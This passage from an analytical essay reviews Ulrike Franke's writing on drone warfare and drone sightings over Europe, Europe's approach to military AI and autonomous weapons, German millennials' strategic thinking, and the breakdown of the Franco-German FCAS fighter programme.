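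Other analysts largely share Franke's view that Western forces adapt slowly. Lofthouse reported that drone warfare had not changed NATO's doctrine, and Kunertova found that Western doctrine lagged and that organisational changes had been modest. She also identified a practical difficulty with Franke's advice. Armed forces want to buy drones faster, more cheaply and in larger numbers, but it is hard to do all three at once. CEPA criticises Western procurement as too expensive and too slow for a war of rapid innovation. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, based on interviews with soldiers, officials and civilians, recommends joint ventures with Ukrainian companies and binding contracts in return for their expertise.

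Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, also wants Western procurement to change, but doubts that aerial drones will dominate for long, because defences against them are improving so fast. If she is right, European governments lost little by not buying quadcopters in 2023. Franke's own example of the 100,000 useless drones supports this. Delay in building factories and supply chains does more harm, because a government can't build them in the first weeks of a war.

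### Sightings over Europe

In 2018 Franke thought that drones were fairly easy to shoot down but hard to detect, and hard to stop at a reasonable cost. She expanded on this in her August 2023 article. Most drones fly low and slowly, and one hit can destroy them, but the defender needs the right equipment in the right place at the right time, and should not spend far more than the drone is worth. Defenders can shoot at a drone, catch it in a net, jam its signal or take over its controls. Each method has limits; jamming, for instance, does not stop a drone that flies without a radio link.

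In late 2024 people saw unidentified drones over American air bases in Britain, and one apparently followed a British naval vessel in Hamburg harbour. When asked about them after her lecture, Franke said nobody really knew what they were or who was flying them.

Franke was more willing to suspect Russia when SRF interviewed her on 9 July 2026. The Swiss army chief had recently told troops that several drones had flown "in formation" over critical infrastructure, but the Swiss defence ministry had not confirmed the incident. Franke said the growing number of sightings worried her. She said many were private drones or mistakes, such as a bird or a plastic bag, but there were signs that more of the flights were espionage. One reason she gave for suspecting Russia was that sightings had risen sharply since the war in Ukraine began.

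She listed several clues that help to tell a spy from a hobbyist:

- Several drones flying in formation are unlikely to be private.
- Fixed-wing drones, which look like small gliders, take more skill to fly than quadcopters.
- A drone that covers an area systematically probably has a purpose.
- Hobby pilots rarely fly at night.

None of these is proof, and Franke presented them as parts of a larger picture. The same caution applies to totals. NewsFlix's *Spionage?* (2026), a German version of an article from *The Economist*, attributes at least 144 incidents in 13 NATO countries between August 2024 and February 2026 to Russian drones. That count depends on how well the investigators distinguished spy drones from hobby drones and birds.

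The interviewer also asked why anyone would send a drone when satellites already provide good pictures of most sites. Franke answered that a drone can show where the entrances are, how they are guarded and when the guards change, and can carry other sensors. In Germany, drones flew over a base where Ukrainian soldiers were training on an air defence system. She suspected that the drones came from Russia and were being used to locate the soldiers' mobile phones. If the same phones appeared at the front two months later, their location could reveal where the air defence missiles were. The interview gives no independent evidence for this suspicion.

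Even the cheapest drone, with no special equipment, can show whether defenders notice it and how they can respond. Zvenyhorodskyi's *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (2026) also treats the incursions as tests of Europe's defences and warns that Russia could use drones against Europe on a much larger scale once the war in Ukraine pauses. In August 2026, *Europa unzureichend auf Drohnenangriffe vorbereitet* reported on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that found Europe poorly prepared for Russian drone attacks.

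Franke thought a state took little risk by sending drones. She said "we" had never brought one down, let alone found the pilot, because the necessary defences were missing. She was apparently referring to unexplained flights over infrastructure, since NATO aircraft had shot down Russian drones over Poland in September 2025. The Leipzig attack came less than four weeks after the interview. It left the police with an unexploded drone to examine, which gave them much more to work with than a surveillance drone that returns to its pilot. The German government named Russia within a month.

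## Military AI and Europe's strategic thinking

Franke had complained that Germany discussed other countries' drone strikes but put off deciding what its own forces needed, and she saw a similar problem when European governments turned to AI. In ECFR papers from 2019 to 2021, she argued that these governments worried about jobs, privacy and ethics but hardly discussed how AI would affect the balance of power. Much of her argument concerned military AI, which is any AI that armed forces use, from software that predicts engine-part failures to weapons that find their own targets.

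### What Europe lacked in 2019

Franke examines how independent Europe is in AI, and what it risks by depending on others, in *Harnessing artificial intelligence*, her chapter in the 2019 ECFR collection *Strategic sovereignty*, edited by Leonard and Shapiro. She compares Europe with the United States and China on talent, data and hardware.

Europe did best on talent. It produced 28 per cent of the AI papers in one large database, more than any other region, but many researchers left for better pay, especially in the United States. Fragmented markets and strict privacy rules limited the data available to European developers, who also depended on American companies for chips. Venture capital was also short, with about €6.5 billion invested in the EU in 2016 compared with €39.4 billion in the United States. Many of the chapter's figures come from banks and industry reports, and some are very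 rough. For example, two estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide differ by a factor of about ten.

Franke recommended sharing anonymised data, funding more ambitious research and teaching the public and policymakers about AI. She also wanted Europe to adopt military AI "within limits", partly because algorithms might help middle powers that could not afford the most expensive weapons. She called regulation a fourth ingredient of AI. Foreign companies need access to the EU's single market, so the EU could make them follow its rules, for instance through trade deals.

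### France and Germany

About six months later, *Not smart enough* (Franke, 2019) examined how Europe's three largest military powers were approaching military AI. Franke used official documents, interviews and reports on industry projects, and found that the French and German approaches differed the most.

France's national AI strategy made defence one of four priority sectors. The defence ministry planned to spend €100 million a year on AI research, and in September 2019 it published the first military AI strategy in Europe. The document described the United States and China as AI "superpowers", placed France in a second circle of countries, and repeatedly warned against depending on foreign companies.

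Germany's 47-page national AI strategy had one sentence on security and defence, which left military research to the ministry responsible. The government mainly wanted to keep German industry competitive, especially small and medium-sized companies. It was comfortable discussing military AI in public only as a subject for arms control. When the army's concepts office published a paper on AI in the land forces in October 2019, a co-author told Franke that the defence ministry was not particularly pleased.

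Britain was somewhere in between, with many projects but no overall strategy. Some of the projects became public only through a freedom of information request, which shows that the comparison is better evidence of what governments were willing to say than of what their forces and companies were doing.

Countries that build weapons together need to know each other's positions on military AI. Franke warned that FCAS could run into trouble if France pushed for more AI, perhaps even autonomous weapons, and Germany did not. In the ECFR paper she asked the European Commission to draft a strategy for coordinating military AI, with areas for joint work and red lines on autonomous weapons. This was a lot to ask, since EU countries make most defence decisions themselves.

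### America and the wider contest over technology

In January 2021, *Artificial divide* (Franke, 2021) examined whether Europe and the United States could work together on AI. Both wanted to, but for different reasons. The Americans were looking for allies against China, while Europeans cared more about ethics and saw American companies as their main competitors. Franke identified four obstacles: the damage to relations under Donald Trump, Europe's wish for digital autonomy, different views of China and, potentially, Brexit.

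She also noticed a contradiction in EU policy. The EU wanted the whole world to adopt ethical AI, but it also hoped to sell it as a European speciality. An agreement with the United States would help the first aim and hurt the second.

Franke advised starting within NATO with uses that hardly anyone objects to, such as maintenance and supply. The ECFR paper also recommended that NATO, and possibly the EU and its member states, join a new American-led partnership on defence AI, which included seven European countries but not Germany.

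In July 2021, Franke and José Ignacio Torreblanca, who headed ECFR's Madrid office, extended the argument to 5G networks, undersea cables and technical standards in *Geo-tech politics*. They asked how technology affects Europe's power and found two kinds of vulnerability: dependence on foreign suppliers and exposure to foreign interference. Very few of the 21 EU countries that had published AI policy documents had mentioned defence in them, and economics or innovation ministries had led the work on almost all the documents. In June 2021, Franke had made a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy*, a study for the European Parliament.

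Franke and Torreblanca proposed a "tech compact" for partner countries. Those that followed EU standards on data, privacy and AI would get better access to the EU's digital market, and the EU would also offer technical assistance, funding guarantees and help with cyber security.

### Does regulation give Europe power?

Together the papers make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI shifts power between states, because it can strengthen economies and armed forces and make some countries dependent on others.
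2. European governments treat AI mainly as a matter of economics, ethics and regulation.
3. Regulation alone does not give Europe enough power.
4. Europe therefore has to build its own capabilities and discuss military uses openly.

Franke's best evidence for the first premise is that Britain was the first country to industrialise with steam, and its rivals took decades to catch up. She also quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. That doesn't show he is right, but governments that believe him will compete anyway.

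The third premise is easier to dispute. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to spread around the world because companies that sell in Europe often find it simplest to follow the same rules everywhere. The EU's data protection law of 2018 is the usual example. The EU had earlier blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, without needing any technology of its own, and it is hard to see why that shouldn't count as power.

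Franke had relied on this power herself in 2019, but by 2021 she was more doubtful. In their paper, she and Torreblanca predict that the Brussels effect "will not easily repeat itself", because governments and companies now understand how closely rules and power are linked.

Later work mostly supports the doubts. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) warns that the EU's recent turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility as a rule-maker. In *Artificial intelligence and EU security*, Calderaro and Blumfelde (2022) accept that rules may protect Europeans from internet giants, but think the rules reveal little about whether the EU can become digitally sovereign.

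Dependence on American technology may also weaken EU regulation. According to *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology*, the United States uses this dependence to press for changes to the rules. The Brussels effect has little influence on military AI, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and foreign armies do not need access to the European market.

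### Autonomous weapons and human control

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Franke thought public debate about such "killer robots" had crowded out discussion of other military uses of AI. But she also wrote in 2019 that people had protested against lethal autonomous weapons "for good reason", and that adopting military AI did not mean Europe should accept or employ them.

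Several of the risks Franke described apply to military AI in general. People can't fully follow how a machine-learning system reaches a decision, so a commander may not foresee its mistakes. Biased training data can cause such mistakes, and an enemy can exploit them. Fast autonomous weapons could give the first country to use them a large advantage, and others might feel they had to follow. She also feared "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can react, much as automated trading can crash a stock market.

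Franke saw good uses for autonomy, such as missile defence, where people are often too slow. She suggested letting machines make some decisions, but not those about targets. In *Artificial divide* she asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions. She reported that the European Parliament had said no in 2018, but did not answer the question herself. The papers don't specify how much human control is enough.

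Franke mentioned more distant dangers only briefly. In 2019 she listed warnings about AI, from unemployment to the end of humanity, and called some of them "worryingly convincing". She otherwise set superintelligence aside and wrote about systems that do one task, which was a fair description of AI then but no longer is.

Many campaigners want limits on autonomous weapons set before armed forces come to rely on them. Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the Austrian ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter called for binding international rules by 2026 and compared the situation to an "Oppenheimer moment". Frank Sauer, one of Franke's podcast co-hosts, has also warned about escalation, in a Konrad Adenauer Foundation interview titled *There's a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out of control*. In *Krieg, KI und Kontrollverlust*, a German anti-militarist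 critique, Marischka argues that manufacturers preparing to build thousands of AI drones a month can't expect a person to control each one.

Benjamin Tallis of the drone manufacturer Helsing replied to such concerns at the event where Wörgetter spoke. He argued that giving a machine a limited task is similar to how commanders already delegate to people. Helsing has an interest in the matter, but others share part of his view. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for responsible use but also argues that military AI saves lives and that Europe's adversaries will field it whatever democracies do.

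The danger of flash wars is the best reason to prioritise limits on military AI. A country can fully understand its own system without knowing how the enemy's system will react, so both sides have to accept the limits. Even if Russia or China refuses, European governments still need to decide what to buy and how to defend themselves.

Sauer combines the two approaches. He wants to preserve human control but also criticises Germany for having no official position on autonomy in weapons. In his view, this hampers cooperation with allies, makes it harder to develop and test systems such as FCAS, and reduces Germany's influence in UN talks.

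### Military AI in 2025 and 2026

European governments say more about military AI than they did in 2019. Germany has ordered attack drones from Helsing. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, treats military AI as a practical question for governments and armed forces. Franke had found no German study on how AI could give the armed forces new capabilities. In June 2026 the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies published one by Werner (2026), *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?* ("Fit(ter) for war through AI?").

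Her criticism that Europe lacked a strategy has held up better. Clingendael's *ReArm Europe* (2025) found no viable short-term strategy for military AI in the EU's rearmament plan, and warned that most of the new equipment might arrive only after 2030. In an opinion piece, *Without an AI boost, Europe's defences face obsolescence*, Merritt also argues that Europe gives defence AI too little priority.

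Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, writes that AI has come to dominate warfare in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran with barely any oversight or accountability. The red lines Franke asked for in 2019 may now matter more than her call for Europe to discuss military uses of AI, which was more urgent at the time.

### German millennials and the use of power

Franke thought that Germans of her own age found it especially hard to think about power, and she explained why in *A Millennial Considers the New German Problem After 30 Years of Peace* (Franke 2021), an essay for *War on the Rocks*. By strategic thinking she means ranking a country's interests, working out what it is able to do, matching its means to its aims, and then looking at its opponents in the same way. She argued that German millennials instead see alliances as friendships and disagreements as conflicts of values, and reject military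 force as an instrument of politics.

She gave two reasons. West German millennials grew up in an exceptionally stable country, protected by NATO and the United States. At 34, Franke had known three chancellors, while an American of her age had lived through seven presidencies. West German millennials had also absorbed the idea of the "end of history", the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy had won the contest between ideologies. Older Germans adopted this belief after the Berlin Wall fell, but her generation had grown up with it.

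Much of the essay's evidence is personal. In wargames with other millennials, nobody's first instinct was to compare each side's interests and capabilities. A friend told Franke that geopolitics "just sounds so much like troop movement!" She also cited a poll in which millennials were the age group most in favour of cutting the defence budget and least in favour of raising it. The poll is the most systematic evidence, but people can oppose military spending for good strategic reasons. Franke said her account best fitted the educated, pro-European West German middle class. East Germans of her age had grown up while their country's institutions and economy collapsed.

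She also anticipated the objection that Germany had pursued its interests successfully, for example with Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia. She replied that the pipeline showed that Germans believed trade had replaced power politics. The invasion of Ukraine nine months later made this look perceptive. But if a policy that benefits Germany can still count as a failure to think strategically, it is hard to say what would disprove her claim.

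On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised the armed forces "new, strong capabilities" in a speech that became known for the word *Zeitenwende*, or turning point. German policy could change quickly. The Greens, whose supporters Franke had described as particularly uneasy about military power, pressed for heavy weapons for Ukraine once in government.

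It is less clear whether Germans also began to think differently. In a 2022 article published by CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, younger Germans discussed Franke's essay and agreed that their generation might still need time to adjust. In *The Strategic Void in Germany's Defense Debate*, Fella and Mengelkamp want Germans to discuss basic questions, such as how a war with Russia would end. Small Wars Journal's *Germany's Zeitenwende Faces Cultural Limits* (2026) suggests that Germany's strategic culture may still hold back its rearmament.

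These criticisms support Franke's description of Germany more than her generational explanation for it. CNAS's *Don't Talk About the War* (2025) accuses Scholz of not being serious about strategy because he campaigned as a "chancellor of peace", but he was 63 when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, too old to be a millennial. Franke had also argued that the refugee crisis of 2015 came too late to shape millennials' outlook, and by that reasoning the invasion did too.

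### The end of the joint fighter

In Franke's view, the Zeitenwende made the German government more attentive to its military interests. She wrote in late 2025 that Berlin had previously valued joint weapons projects mainly as a form of European cooperation. After the invasion, it looked more closely at what it was buying and grew closer to its defence industry. This was nearer to the strategic thinking she had called for, but it made compromise with France over FCAS harder.

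FCAS was a €100 billion project for a new fighter, a swarm of drones to accompany it, and a "combat cloud" network to connect them with other systems. France's Dassault led work on the fighter, and Airbus led work on the drones and the cloud. ECFR's *The trouble with FCAS* describes a long quarrel over what "leadership" meant. Dassault wanted to choose its subcontractors and share little intellectual property, while Germany wanted to share knowledge because it hoped to learn how to build such an aircraft.

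Dassault had little reason to agree. It had built France's current fighter, the Rafale, by itself, and the Rafale accounted for two-thirds of the country's €27 billion in arms exports in 2022. Sharing what it knew could strengthen a competitor. The two countries also wanted different aircraft. France needed a lighter one that could fly from its carriers, while Germany preferred a heavier one with a longer range.

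According to Janes (2026), joint work on the FCAS fighter ended on 9 June 2026, but work continues in six other areas of the programme, including the drones and the cloud. DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, points out that the dispute had already stalled some of this work.

Franke said in an interview that month that Dassault had a reputation for being difficult. But she saw a deeper flaw in the project's design, which had brought together rivals who "never really had the incentive to properly work together", as quoted by PubAffairs Bruxelles.

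Others divide the blame differently. Noll's *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma* (2026) reports that the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the industry and said the governments' hands were tied. Jean-Pierre Maulny, a French analyst quoted in SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026), blames the two governments for agreeing on an equal split in 2017 without asking whether it could work. In Ifri's *FCAS project failure*, Jeanette Süß emphasises that France and Germany have very different strategic cultures.

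Franke's explanation accounts for both the companies' decision to protect their interests and the governments' mistake of setting up a project that required them not to. In 1985, France left the project that became the Eurofighter after a similar dispute over leadership and whether the aircraft should be light enough for carriers. But companies from Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter together, so competitors can cooperate when their governments want roughly the same aircraft. Franke herself named different military requirements as a problem for the Franco-German tank project, which is also in difficulty.

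Franke volunteers in a group at Airbus that considers how FCAS can use new technologies responsibly, which connects her to one side of the dispute. She disclosed this in her 2025 article, and her explanation of the dispute does not mainly blame Dassault. Her 2019 warning of trouble proved right, but she was wrong about the cause. The partners fell out over leadership and intellectual property, and disagreement about AI played no visible part.

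Franke called the collapse bad news for European defence, but she also described FCAS as "a project of another era" and thought France and Germany might cooperate better now that they could move on. For now, they are moving on separately. The French defence minister told parliament that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested would help France continue work on a fighter, according to AFP's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* (2026). Two days after the joint work ended, Airbus and twelve other German and Spanish companies formed a group to build their own fighter.
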